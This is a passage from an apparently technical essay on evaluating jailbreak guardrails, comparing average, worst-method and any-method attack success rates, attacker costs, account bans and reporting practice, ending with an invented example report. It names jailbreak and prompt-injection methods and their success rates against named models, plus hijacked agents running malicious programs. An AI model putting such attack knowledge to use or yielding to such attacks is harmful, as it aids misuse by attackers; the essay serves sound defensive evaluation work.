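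Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates complement each other because they work on different requests. That may be true, but PAIR also depends on chance, and three templates give the attacker three searches instead of one. With only one round each, the templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of the requests. If successes were independent, at least one template would succeed on 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 49%, and the measured figure was 48%. Repeating the best template three times might have done about as well. To find out, a tester would have to compare the three templates with three runs of one template.

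The same problem affects any pool of methods. If nine methods each succeed on 10% of goals, the any-method rate can range from 10%, when they all succeed on the same goals, to 90%, when no two succeed on the same goal. If every method has an independent 10% chance on every goal, the rate is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, but nine runs of one of them would also reach 61%. An any-method rate of 61% is therefore evidence of nine different weaknesses only if repeating a single method nine times gives a clearly lower figure.

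### The highest of several noisy rates

The worst-method rate has a different problem. Suppose again that nine methods each have a true success rate of 10%, and a tester tries each of them on 100 goals. Chance will put some of the measured rates above 10% and some below, and the tester reports the highest. If the results are independent, that highest rate will average about 14.6%. (A normal approximation gives nearly the same answer. The standard error of each rate is 3 points, and the largest of nine normal values lies on average 1.485 standard errors above the mean, which gives 14.5%.)

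This bias grows with the number of methods. With three methods instead of nine, the highest rate would average about 12.6%, so a guardrail would look worse just because someone tested it with more methods. More trials reduce the bias. With 1,000 goals per method, the highest of nine rates would average about 11.4%.

The bias is small when one method is far ahead of the rest. In Wang and colleagues' tests against GuardReasoner, for example, X-Teaming succeeded 92% of the time and the next most successful method only 14.3%. In the *MixAT* results, which used just 40 requests per method, the bias is probably larger for LAT SFT, whose three highest rates were 30%, 30% and 27.5%, than for CAT, whose highest rate was 55% and next highest 27.5%. The real gap between the two models may therefore be larger than 25 points.

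One remedy is to report upper confidence bounds as well as the highest measured rate. If the highest of the nine rates is 15 successes out of 100, a standard 95% upper bound for that method is about 22%. The largest of the nine upper bounds is a valid 95% upper bound for the worst-method rate, with no correction for the number of methods, because the bound for the truly worst method holds at least 95% of the time and the largest bound can't be lower than that one.

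A lower bound needs a correction because, with nine methods, at least one is fairly likely to have a high measured rate by chance. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% error by nine, which lowers the bound from about 9.5% to about 7%. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the worst-method rate is at least 7%. The measured 15% is consistent with a true rate of 10% for every method.

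Another remedy is to choose the worst method on one half of the goals and measure it on the other half. Any luck that raised the method's rate in the first half doesn't carry over to the second. If all nine methods have a true rate of 10%, the second measurement will average 10%.

Splitting the goals makes the second measurement noisier, because it uses only half of them. The second measurement also tends to be too low when the methods' true rates differ, because the tester sometimes picks the weaker method from the first half. With two methods whose true rates are 10% and 14%, and 50 goals in each half, the tester would choose the weaker method about a quarter of the time. The second measurement would then average about 13%, while the higher of the two measured rates over all 100 goals would average about 14.5%. The true worst-method rate, 14%, lies between these averages. Since the two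 approaches err in opposite directions on average, a tester could reasonably report both.

For an adaptive attack, the second measurement has to include a new search on the new goals, rather than reusing prompts from the first search.

### The score depends on the attack set

Adding a method can't lower the any-method rate, because goals that other methods have achieved still count. Liu and colleagues prove this, and also that the gains diminish, meaning that a new method adds no more achieved goals to a large set of methods than it would to a smaller set inside it. Adding a method can't lower the worst-method rate either, but it can raise or lower the mean.

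In results from Maple and colleagues, the mean success rate depends much more on which settings are included than the other two measures do. They tested an attack that teaches the target model a code made by swapping letters and then sends the request in that code. Over 36 settings on Mistral-7B, the mean success rate was 15.9%, the highest was 81%, and at least one setting worked on each of the 100 requests. But the six most successful settings left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request wasn't in code. Dropping the other 30 settings, which mostly failed, would raise the mean to 65.7%, leave the highest rate at 81%, and lower the any-method rate from 100% to 95%.

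Judging errors add up across methods, as they do across repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed attacks and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe system would have a mean success rate of 2%, but an any-method rate of 17% with nine methods and 45% with thirty. The any-method rates would be lower if the errors were clustered. Such errors may have affected the results for the letter-swapping attack on Llama 3.1 8B, which had a mean success rate of 2.7% and an any-method rate of 43% over 36 settings. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of failures could by itself produce an any-method rate of 30% over that many settings.

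Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects and combines answers, and not just the judge's accuracy on single answers. A tester can also have people check the reported successes. One confirmed success shows that a goal was achieved, so the reviewers can then move on to the next goal. Checking only reported successes won't find successes that the judge missed.

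Any-method rates from different attack sets are generally not comparable. A guardrail with a rate of 40% over four methods may be safer or less safe than one with 60% over twelve. The exception is when the smaller set is part of the larger one and everything else is equal, including the goals, the judge and each method's budget. If guardrail A has a rate of 60% over four methods, and guardrail B has 40% over those four and eight more, then A's rate over all twelve must be at least 60%, which is worse than B's. Scionis and colleagues use this reasoning to save computation on image classifiers. If a new defence does worse against their 4,000-query set than an established one does against the 12,000-query set, they reject it without running the rest. A good result against the smaller set doesn't show that the new defence is better, because the remaining attacks might still succeed.

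## The argument for reporting the minimum, premise by premise

A tester decides how many attacks of each kind go into a test. A real attacker can ignore that mix and use whichever method works best. Goodfellow made this argument about image classifiers in 2018. Applied to guardrails, it has five premises:

1. Attackers choose their method.
2. They can find the method that works.
3. Its extra cost is small compared with what success is worth to them.
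4. One success does the harm, however many other attacks fail.
5. The test includes something close to the strongest method available.

If all five are true, the risk depends on the attack method that the guardrail handles worst, and an average over methods understates it. The figure to report is then the minimum, meaning the lowest recall or robustness on any one method. (The corresponding attack success rate is the highest one.)

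### When the attacker picks the mix

Suppose method j succeeds at the rate aⱼ, and an attacker uses it for a share pⱼ of their attacks. Their expected success rate is

S = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₘaₘ,

which is a weighted mean, like the pooled score. When the tester fixes the shares, S can fall anywhere between the lowest rate and the highest. When the attacker picks them, the largest possible S is the highest single rate. S can't exceed that rate, because the shares add up to one and no method does better than the best one, and the attacker reaches it by using the best method every time. The tester's weights drop out of the result.

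Average robustness can be much higher than robustness against the strongest attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on each of ten models. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time on average and half of them never worked, but one, Mousetrap, succeeded 82% of the time. An attacker who used Mousetrap would succeed nine times as often as one who picked attacks at random. *Auto-ART* (2026) found a smaller gap for ten image classifiers, whose average robustness over several kinds of image change was 11.2 percentage points higher than their robustness against the worst kind.

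Researchers who study fairness also report a classifier's accuracy on the group it serves worst, because ignoring that group would be unfair. A diagnostic model's average accuracy still predicts its total number of errors if the mix of patients stays the same, since patients don't choose their age or sex to defeat the model. With guardrails there is also a practical reason to report the minimum, because attackers may switch to the kind of attack the guardrail handles worst, and the old average would then predict errors poorly.

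The result assumes that the guardrail stays the same while the attacker chooses. In a laboratory game that Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta describe in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, an attacker wins by taking any one of several targets, while the defender has to hold them all. Under one of the two contest rules they tested, attackers went for a single target more than 80% of the time, as theory predicts, but chose it at random. If the choice had been predictable, the defender could have concentrated on that target. A guardrail vendor who sees many attacks of one kind can likewise retrain the guardrail against them, so a measured minimum may not last beyond the next update.

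How much the attacker knows also matters. The mean over methods describes an attacker who picks a method at random, the worst-method rate describes one who knows which method works best overall, and the any-method rate describes one who can try every method on every goal.

### Do attackers choose?

Many people who misuse a chatbot probably don't look for the strongest method. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) draws on 2.2 million real conversations, some from hacking events, to compare jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats on measures such as vocabulary, predictability and length. Only three of the 36 comparisons showed even a small difference. The paper concludes that users are stuck at a level of complexity not much above normal conversation.

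That conclusion depends on how Creo and colleagues identified jailbreaks. They counted a conversation as an attempt if an automatic classifier rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if it rated the model's reply as toxic too. An insult could count as a jailbreak attempt, while a polite Crescendo conversation could count as normal. The study is therefore weak evidence about patient attackers, though it is decent evidence about people who type offensive things into chatbots. Creo and colleagues also warn that ordinary users could copy more sophisticated jailbreaks once researchers publish them.

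Professional attackers don't always use elaborate methods either. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers misuse in the last quarter of 2025, describes attackers who prompted Gemini with the persona of a cybersecurity expert, one of the simplest kinds of jailbreak. It also describes an underground market in jailbreak services, where attackers can buy a method instead of finding one. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing adversaries' use of generative models as "industrial-scale". That term refers to the volume of misuse, most of which could still consist of simple prompts.

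Even if most attackers are opportunists, determined attackers can cause much of the harm. Suppose 950 of 1,000 attackers are opportunists who paste in a fixed prompt that works 5% of the time, and the other 50 are determined attackers who use a method that works 60% of the time. The opportunists succeed about 48 times and the determined attackers 30 times, so 5% of the attackers produce 39% of the successes. If each success by a determined attacker does ten times as much harm as one by an opportunist, the determined attackers cause 86% of the harm.

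The overall success rate in this example is 7.75%. Neither the plain average of the two methods (32.5%) nor the worst-method rate (60%) is a good estimate of it. To calculate the overall rate, an operator needs the success rate for each method and an estimate of how many people use it.

### Can they find the method that works?

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, tested whether someone without expertise could learn which jailbreak to use. They gave a learning algorithm 70 known single-turn jailbreaks. It picked one for each harmful request and shifted its later choices toward those that had succeeded. After training on 9,036 requests, it was tested on 1,239 new ones. Across 15 open models, the two algorithms they compared with random choice outperformed it by about 27 and 37 percentage points.

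The attacker doesn't always have to practise on the target. Choices learned on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model succeeded 87% of the time on the 27-billion-parameter version, only 2 percentage points less than choices learned on the larger model. But when Shukla and colleagues applied choices learned on a Llama model to Grok, a commercial model, the success rate was 21%. The open models were also easy targets, since they answered about 44% of the requests without a jailbreak.

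Nine thousand harmful requests would be hard to hide from a commercial provider, which can ban accounts. Suppose a guardrail misses 5% of attempts, every missed attempt succeeds, and the provider closes an account after three flags. The attacker fails only if the guardrail flags each of the first three attempts, so if the attempts are independent, the chance of success is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

With 50 attempts and no ban, it would be 92%. An attacker who can open new accounts would reach 54% with five and 93% with 17.

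False alarms also count toward a ban, which limits how strict the provider can make the rule. If the guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages at random, a user who sends 300 of them has a 58% chance of getting at least three flags. A workable rule would have to count only serious flags, or only those within a short period.

Bans also do little against an attacker who already knows what works. An attacker using a method that the guardrail misses 60% of the time has a 94% chance of succeeding before the third flag. On GPT-OSS-120B, an attacker who ran three of the 30 *Jailbreak Foundry* attacks at random on the same goal would succeed at most 27% of the time on average, while one who knew about Mousetrap and ran it once would succeed 82% of the time. Bans therefore protect much better against attackers who have to search for a working method on the live service than against those who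 search elsewhere.

Goodfellow anticipated this and pointed out that an attacker with a copy of the model can test attacks privately and send only the best one. Anyone can do that with a downloadable guardrail such as Llama Guard. If the filter is private, the attacker has to practise on a substitute and hope the results carry over, which they did only partly on Grok.

### What the stronger method costs

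Costs can make the method with the highest success rate a poor choice. Let V be what success is worth to the attacker. A single try at a method with success rate a and cost c is worth aV − c on average. Compare a method that succeeds 60% of the time and costs 50 with one that succeeds 5% of the time and costs 1. The expensive method is the better choice only if

0.60V − 50 > 0.05V − 1, that is, V > 49/0.55 ≈ 89.

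An attacker who values a successful attack at less than 20 wouldn't try either method. Between 20 and 89, the attacker prefers the cheaper method, and the guardrail's worst result is against the other method, which this attacker wouldn't use.

Retries can change which method is more dangerous. If attempts are independent and unlimited, the cheap method needs 20 tries on average, so a success costs 20. The expensive method costs about 83 per success, so no attacker would prefer it at any value of V. The cheap method is then more dangerous despite its lower success rate. But if a ban stops the cheap method after three failures, a single try at the expensive method becomes the better choice once V exceeds about 103. A minimum based on success per attempt can therefore point to the wrong method when costs differ widely.

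Some measured costs are very low. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the report behind FAR.AI's cost estimates, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks by combining techniques from a set of 67, some published and some home-made. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each universal jailbreak found this way cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of 500 combinations that an experienced tester put together by hand, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini.

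An attacker can also save money by giving up early on bad combinations. In Timm and colleagues' cost model, the attacker tries each combination on eight requests and runs the full test only if at least half succeed. For chemical weapons on Gemini 3.1 Pro, this lowers the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak from about $3,300 to $307.

These estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and the formula leaves out the cost of replacing banned accounts. If a search produced 100 flagged requests and each account was banned after three, the attacker would need 34 accounts. At an invented price of $10 each, they would cost $340, more than the average search on either model. That would hardly deter someone seeking help with a weapon of mass destruction, but it might deter a teenager who wants a rude poem.

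*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for estimating how much longer an attack takes because of the safeguards, then how many attackers would still persist. Suppose an attacker has 20 days and could make ten requests a day to an unprotected model. If getting around the safeguards adds a tenth of a day to each request, the attacker gets 100 answers instead of 200, and is about as dangerous as someone who had ten days with the unprotected model.

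This approach counts bans as lost time. The testers keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds to their recorded time, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The testers can use any attacks they like, so the estimate reflects the best methods they found, which is something close to the worst case. The developer then averages over attackers, who differ in how long they are willing to keep trying.

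### Does one success do the harm?

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines risk as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. By that definition, the success rate matters even for a catastrophe, because two expected successes a year are worse than one. Severity changes which attackers matter most. If one success could kill thousands of people, a few determined attackers can matter more than any number of opportunists.

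For minor harms, the total number of harms matters, and average recall predicts it. If the attacks on the two invented guardrails from the section on arithmetic were attempts to produce abusive messages, Guardrail A would let through 1,700 of 10,000 attacks in the original mix, and Guardrail B would let through 2,300. A would prevent 600 more abusive messages, even though its lowest recall on any method is 30% and B's is 60%. An operator who chose by the minimum would pick B and would get more abuse as long as the mix stayed the same.

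Serious harm often takes more than one answer. Clymer and colleagues model attackers who spend at least two weeks on a project and need many requests answered. For such attackers, a method that works once is much less dangerous than one that works reliably, which is a good reason for Timm and colleagues' 75% threshold. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to cause significant harm. In those cases, the premise that one success does the harm is almost literally true.

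A successful attack may also give the attacker nothing new. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures misuse by uplift, which is how much more often an attacker completes harmful tasks with a strong, guarded model than with a weaker model that never refuses. If an attacker completes 50% of the tasks with the weak model and 60% by jailbreaking the strong one, the uplift is only 10 points. If the rates on harder tasks are 5% and 40%, the uplift is 35 points, even though the attack on the strong model succeeds less often. A minimum measured on easy requests can therefore exaggerate the danger.

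The same reasoning applies to rival products. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker who fails against one company's safeguards can try another company's model. If a capable competitor's model costs $58 to jailbreak, a weakness in a better-protected model adds little danger while the competitor's model stays that weak. The minimum that matters to the public is therefore the one across both models and attack methods. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes this point in its subtitle, which calls frontier AI only as safe as its weakest model.

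### Does the test contain the strongest method?

Apart from sampling and judging errors, a measured minimum is an upper limit on true robustness. If a guardrail catches 70% of attempts that use the most successful attack in the test, its recall against the best attack that exists is 70% or less. How much less is unknown, which is why Nasr and colleagues say that when a defence holds up in a test, the test has only failed to show that it is broken.

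The gap can be enormous. In an experiment with an AI agent, *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) found an average attack success rate of 0% with Prompt Guard in place. An average of 0% means no attack succeeded, so the worst-method rate was also 0%. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded 94% of the time against a version of the same filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested prompt injections on a different model, so attack strength explains only part of the difference. Still, a buyer who saw only the weaker test's worst result would have thought the filter nearly perfect.

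Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because running them for every combination and goal would have cost too much. They note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Their finding of no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol therefore applies only to fixed attacks.

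The minimum depends on the test conditions as well as the attacks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) argues that testing a model only in its default state can miss weaknesses that appear in other states. A full minimum would have to cover the states in which people use the model, and nobody has yet worked out which ones to include.

So the hardest premise to defend is that the test includes the strongest attack. Even if it doesn't, that is no reason to report the average instead. Without the strongest attack, the minimum score understates the danger from a skilled attacker, and the average understates it at least as much because it can't be lower than the minimum.

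### When every guardrail fails, and who gets blamed

A worst-case figure can stop distinguishing between products. On Vicuna, X-Teaming succeeded at least 90% of the time against every guardrail configuration in the tests described earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a similar result for models: the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested.

The time required still differed between systems, ranging from 10 minutes to 7 hours. It also varied by subject, with biological misuse taking 5 hours and other harmful content 10 minutes. A developer who raises the time from minutes to hours has made real progress, but a minimum based on whether the attack eventually succeeds would not show it.

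The opposite problem arises when no attack works. In Timm and colleagues' results, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie with the same lower bound on cost, about $14,200. The bound is the same for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the random search also found no universal jailbreak. The bound probably reflects how much the testers searched more than any difference between the models.

Between these extremes, the minimum can rank guardrails well. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested filters for robots against five attacks. RoboSafe let through 16.8% of the kind of attack it handled worst, while the runner-up let through 22.1% on average. The runner-up's worst result can't be better than its average, so RoboSafe ranks first by both worst result and average. It still ranked last overall because it had the worst usability and speed.

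A more awkward objection is that reporting the minimum puts careful testers at a disadvantage. Suppose two vendors sell the same guardrail. One tests it only on fixed prompts and reports a lowest recall of 95%. The other also runs TAP, finds that the guardrail catches 30% of those attacks, and has to report 30%, so it looks much worse even though its extra testing was useful.

Vendors are tempted to leave out hard attacks whether they report an average or a minimum, but adding easy attacks can improve only the average.

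The best remedy is for an outside tester to run the same attacks with the same budget on every product. Where that isn't possible, a buyer could agree on a list of methods with the vendor in advance and count any that the vendor skipped as a complete failure. Testing another method on the list could then only help the vendor's score.

### Which figure for which decision

An average is the right figure for estimating totals, such as how many abusive messages will reach users next month or how many reviewers a service needs, as long as the average is weighted by how often the service receives each type of attack.

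The minimum matters most when a developer is deciding whether to release a model that could help someone cause a disaster. Most of the risk there comes from determined attackers, and strong results against other attack methods don't compensate for one method that works. The developer may not even need to know how often attacks succeed, because a single easy, reliable jailbreak can be enough to delay a release. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red teaming that measures attack success rates from red teaming that serves as an "existence proof".

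Choosing between two guardrails usually takes both figures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls it unhelpful to report that one defence is stronger against attack X and the other against attack Y, and recommends comparing them on the best attack for each example instead. That advice fits when the attacker can try every attack. An operator who faces many opportunists and a few experts can use the separate results, because the better choice depends on how many of each there are and how much damage they can do. Developers also need both figures when they update a guardrail, because a change can improve the average without fixing the worst weakness.

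A release rule based on the minimum alone could also be too strict. If it assumes an attacker with unlimited time, money and accounts, nearly every system will fail, and developers will learn to ignore the result. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. The rule needs a limit on the attacker's effort, which requires a judgment about how much effort a real attacker would be willing to make.

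## How results are reported today and what a sufficient report contains

An operator can weigh the average against the minimum only if the tester publishes enough to calculate both. Guardrail papers from 2026 vary a good deal in how much of this they report. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a small filter for Russian and English text. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which language models debate whether an answer breaks a written policy. *GuardrailAgent*, the filter described earlier, keeps a library of known jailbreaks.

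| | HiveTraceGuard-Pro | CourtGuard | GuardrailAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Fixed, one turn at a time | Saved prompts and answers | Fixed prompts, some adapted to the target model |
| Main score | Mean over 19 benchmark groups | Mean over 8 datasets | Mean over 9 attack methods |
| Attacks adapted to the guardrail | None | None | Side experiments only |
| False positive rate | 26.8% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
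| Sample | 44 datasets | 50 to 450 items per dataset | 160 goals per method |
| Confidence intervals | For one test set | None in the main results | None |

The false positive rates come from different collections of harmless text, so they don't rank the three products.

### What the guardrail papers report

Oblakov and colleagues rank 35 guardrails by the geometric mean of 19 group scores, which is the 19th root of their product. One very low score lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, but the difference is small with so many scores. A guardrail that scored 0.80 on 18 groups and 0.20 on the last would have an ordinary average of 0.768 and a geometric mean of 0.744, close to HiveTraceGuard-Pro's 0.743. Seven of the 19 groups contain only attacks, so a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on them.

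The paper uses three kinds of F1. "Macro-F1" averages the F1 for harmful items with the F1 for safe ones. "Harm-F1" covers harmful items only, and "combined-F1" uses the same formula as harm-F1 but comes from a different testing program. On a set of disguised Russian requests, the three are nearly equal, at 0.866, 0.852 and 0.853. But on a set of 945 answers, the same guardrail gets an F1 of 0.756 from one program and 0.671 from the other. Only 6.5% of those answers are harmful, so 15 more false alarms and one more miss were enough to cause the drop.

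Oblakov and colleagues are unusually open about weaknesses. Their filter missed only 4 of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, but they report that at least 27.1% of that test set overlaps with the training data. Without the three benchmark groups they wrote themselves, the filter falls from third place to fifth. They also break down false alarms by type of text. The filter flagged 1.6% of ordinary harmless requests in Russian and 26.2% of those typed with the wrong keyboard layout.

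Suleymanov and colleagues give eight datasets equal weight in their average, although one has 50 items and another has 450. CourtGuard's best version has an average F1 of 0.86, with 1.00 on the smallest dataset and 0.58 on a collection of real users' chats. The smallest dataset contains only successful attacks, so a guardrail that blocked everything would also score 1.00 on it.

A second CourtGuard test does pool answers produced by different attack methods, nine in all, including PAIR, TAP and GCG. The main table gives each guardrail one recall for all nine. One version of CourtGuard has a recall of 95.7%, but if each method supplied an equal share of the harmful answers, recall on one of them could be as low as 61%.

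Three people labelled those answers according to a safety policy from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. Suleymanov and colleagues say that one rival did well because its instructions follow the same policy. CourtGuard looks up rules in that policy too, so it probably has a similar advantage.

*GuardrailAgent* is the most useful of the three for finding a weak spot because it has a column for every attack method. However, it doesn't report the query budgets behind its PAIR and TAP prompts, and the figures for individual methods are less precise than they look. For example, its lead of about 9 points over Llama Guard 4 on PAIR attacks against ChatGLM3-6B could be chance, because the margin of error with 160 goals is about 10 points.

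GuardrailAgent also updates its library automatically, as often as weekly. Its published results come from a library of about 2,400 prompts and summaries of 30 papers, but a customer's copy may have different contents by the time someone attacks it. A score for this kind of guardrail therefore needs a date as well as a version number.

AI evaluations in general often omit intervals. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an earlier review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

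### What developers report about their models

Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with most major models. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes single-turn and multi-turn results separately. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but performed about as well as its predecessor over several turns. A pooled score would have made the single-turn decline harder to see.

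A report also has to specify the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. A jailbreak rate measured on Mythos could therefore be much higher than Fable's. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, lists browser results with and without safeguards. It also gives success rates after one attempt and after 100.

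A figure based on many attempts can be impossible to interpret if the report omits its unit. Digital Applied's (2026) blog summary of the card for Claude Fable 5 gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive prompt injections against coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, the attacks almost never succeeded. But if it is the share of individual attempts that worked, and attempts were independent, an attacker making 200 attempts would succeed in about 56% of scenarios.

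OpenAI reports one total for its cybersecurity jailbreak tests. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could still have failed every time against a single attack method if that method supplied 8.5% of the requests or less. In the summary of Astra's system card, OpenAI also says the model is significantly more robust "across longer trajectories", but gives no figure there.

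A figure for one attack method can also mislead if it stands alone. Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new classifier for the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed a known problem, but it would be a poor estimate of the classifier's worst case because developers do best on the attack they have just trained against.

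### What official bodies advise

The clearest official advice comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute and part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, covers prompt injections against a model that uses software tools. The tested system had no separate guardrail, but the advice on measurement also applies to guardrails.

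CAISI recommends adapting attacks to the system under test. The strongest standard attack hijacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks using some of the user tasks, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. If they had tested on the same tasks, some of the increase could have come from tailoring the attacks to those tasks.

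CAISI also recommends looking at each of the attacker's tasks separately. The average success rate over five tasks was 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. Running the program often succeeded and could enable many other attacks. Stealing and deleting a user's files succeeded much less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it because the damage would be severe.

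Finally, CAISI recommends repeated attempts. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had independently had a 57% chance of success, 25 tries would have brought the rate to almost exactly 100%. About a fifth of the attacks must therefore have failed on every try, or nearly every try. Because attacks differ this much, testers need to measure the success rate over repeated attempts rather than calculate it from the single-attempt average.

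CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model, so a score based only on whether anyone succeeded would rate the models equally, even though the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Testers who must reuse saved attacks should therefore prefer those developed against a strong system, and name that system.

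None of this amounts to a reporting standard. In January 2026, a year after the first post, CAISI (2026) published a request for information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it does not specify how many attempts the attacker gets or whether providers must separate the results by attack method.

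### What to disclose about a multi-turn test

Ulurmak and Kurban ask for four facts about any multi-turn test:

- **The maximum number of turns.** A limit of five can hide an attack that needs eight.
- **Whether the attacker sees hidden signals.** An attacker who can read a filter's confidence score, as in Nasr and colleagues' tests, can tell which changes help even while every attempt is blocked.
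- **Whether the conversation resets between trials.** In Jain and colleagues' experiment, letting the target remember earlier rounds nearly halved the attacker's success rate.
- **What counts as success.** One harmful answer is a lower bar than a completed harmful task.

They also want testers to choose the attempt budget in advance and report results at several points along it. Otherwise a vendor could run 100 attempts, see that the guardrail held up well for the first 20, and publish only those. Ulurmak and Kurban ask for success per attempt and over all attempts, confidence intervals, and a check that the attempts aren't near copies of each other, since prompts that differ by one comma are hardly separate attempts.

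They propose a table for any defence that lists harmful answers beside the drawbacks for ordinary users, such as delays and refusals of harmless requests. The table would also state the model version, how well the judge agreed with people, and whether the attacks adapted to the defence. They recommend including both attacks that the developer held back, to test whether the defence works on more than its training examples, and a new adaptive search, to test whether the defence has created a different weakness.

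These requirements are sensible, and most take little effort to meet because the tester already knows the answers. For a guardrail tested on several attack methods, the table would also need a row for each method and separate false positive rates for messages and conversations, since the two rates can differ widely.

### A filled-in example

Take an invented guardrail that reads the whole conversation and checks each answer before the user sees it. Its report would begin with the conditions of the test:

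- The tester fixed the guardrail's version and threshold beforehand, along with the target model and its instructions.
- Every attack method had the same 200 attack goals, none of which the developer had used in training.
- The attacker saw each answer, or a notice that the guardrail had blocked it, but never the guardrail's score.
- TAP started a new conversation with every prompt. Crescendo continued its conversation and could start over four times.
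- A goal counted as missed if at least one answer that would really help with it reached the attacker. An automatic judge picked out candidates, and two people confirmed them.

The results by attack method would follow. The unit throughout is one attack goal:

| Attack method | Budget per goal | Success without guardrail | Missed with guardrail | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 1 prompt | 20% | 6 of 200 (3%) | 1.4–6.4% |
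| Replayed conversations | 1 conversation, up to 8 turns | 55% | 24 of 200 (12%) | 8.2–17.2% |
| Random rewording | 60 prompts, no feedback | 45% | 30 of 200 (15%) | 10.7–20.6% |
| TAP | 60 prompts | 80% | 60 of 200 (30%) | 24.1–36.7% |
| Crescendo | 5 conversations, up to 10 turns each | 75% | 70 of 200 (35%) | 28.7–41.8% |

Random rewording is a control. It gets as many prompts as TAP but can't adapt to the replies, and it succeeds half as often, so the number of prompts alone doesn't explain TAP's result. Comparison with the column without the guardrail shows that the guardrail prevents 85% of the successes that fixed prompts would have had, but only about half of Crescendo's.

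For TAP, the report would also show how the miss rate changes with the number of prompts, for example 7% after 10 prompts, 19% after 30 and 30% after 60. The rate is still rising steadily at 60 prompts, so an attacker with 100 would probably do better than 30%.

The summary figures come last, each with the decision it serves:

| Figure | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| False positives per message | 60 of 20,000 (0.3%) | How many flagged messages reviewers must handle |
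| False positives per conversation | 48 of 4,000 (1.2%) | Whether customers will put up with the guardrail |
| Worst-method rate | 35% (Crescendo) | Whether to rely on the guardrail where one success could do great harm |
| Any-method rate | 96 of 200 (48%) | How much protection remains against someone who tries everything |
| Average weighted by expected use | 4.6% | How many harmful answers to expect |

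The results by method also help the developer decide what to fix first. Here the developer should probably work on both TAP and Crescendo, because the 5-point gap between them could easily be chance. For the same reason, the report should give an upper bound for the worst-method rate. The highest of the five upper bounds is about 42%, and a cautious buyer would plan for that.

The weighted average of 4.6% is based on the assumption that attackers on this service use fixed prompts for 90% of their goals, replayed conversations for 4%, random rewording for 3%, TAP for 2% and Crescendo for 1%. With equal weights, the average would be 19%. Both figures are correct, so a report that gave either one without its weights would be of little use. Publishing the weights also lets buyers substitute their own. If attackers used Crescendo for 10% of their goals and fixed prompts for 81%, the average would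 rise to 7.5%.

The any-method rate is mainly useful for comparing versions of the same guardrail tested with the same methods and budgets.

### What the extra detail costs

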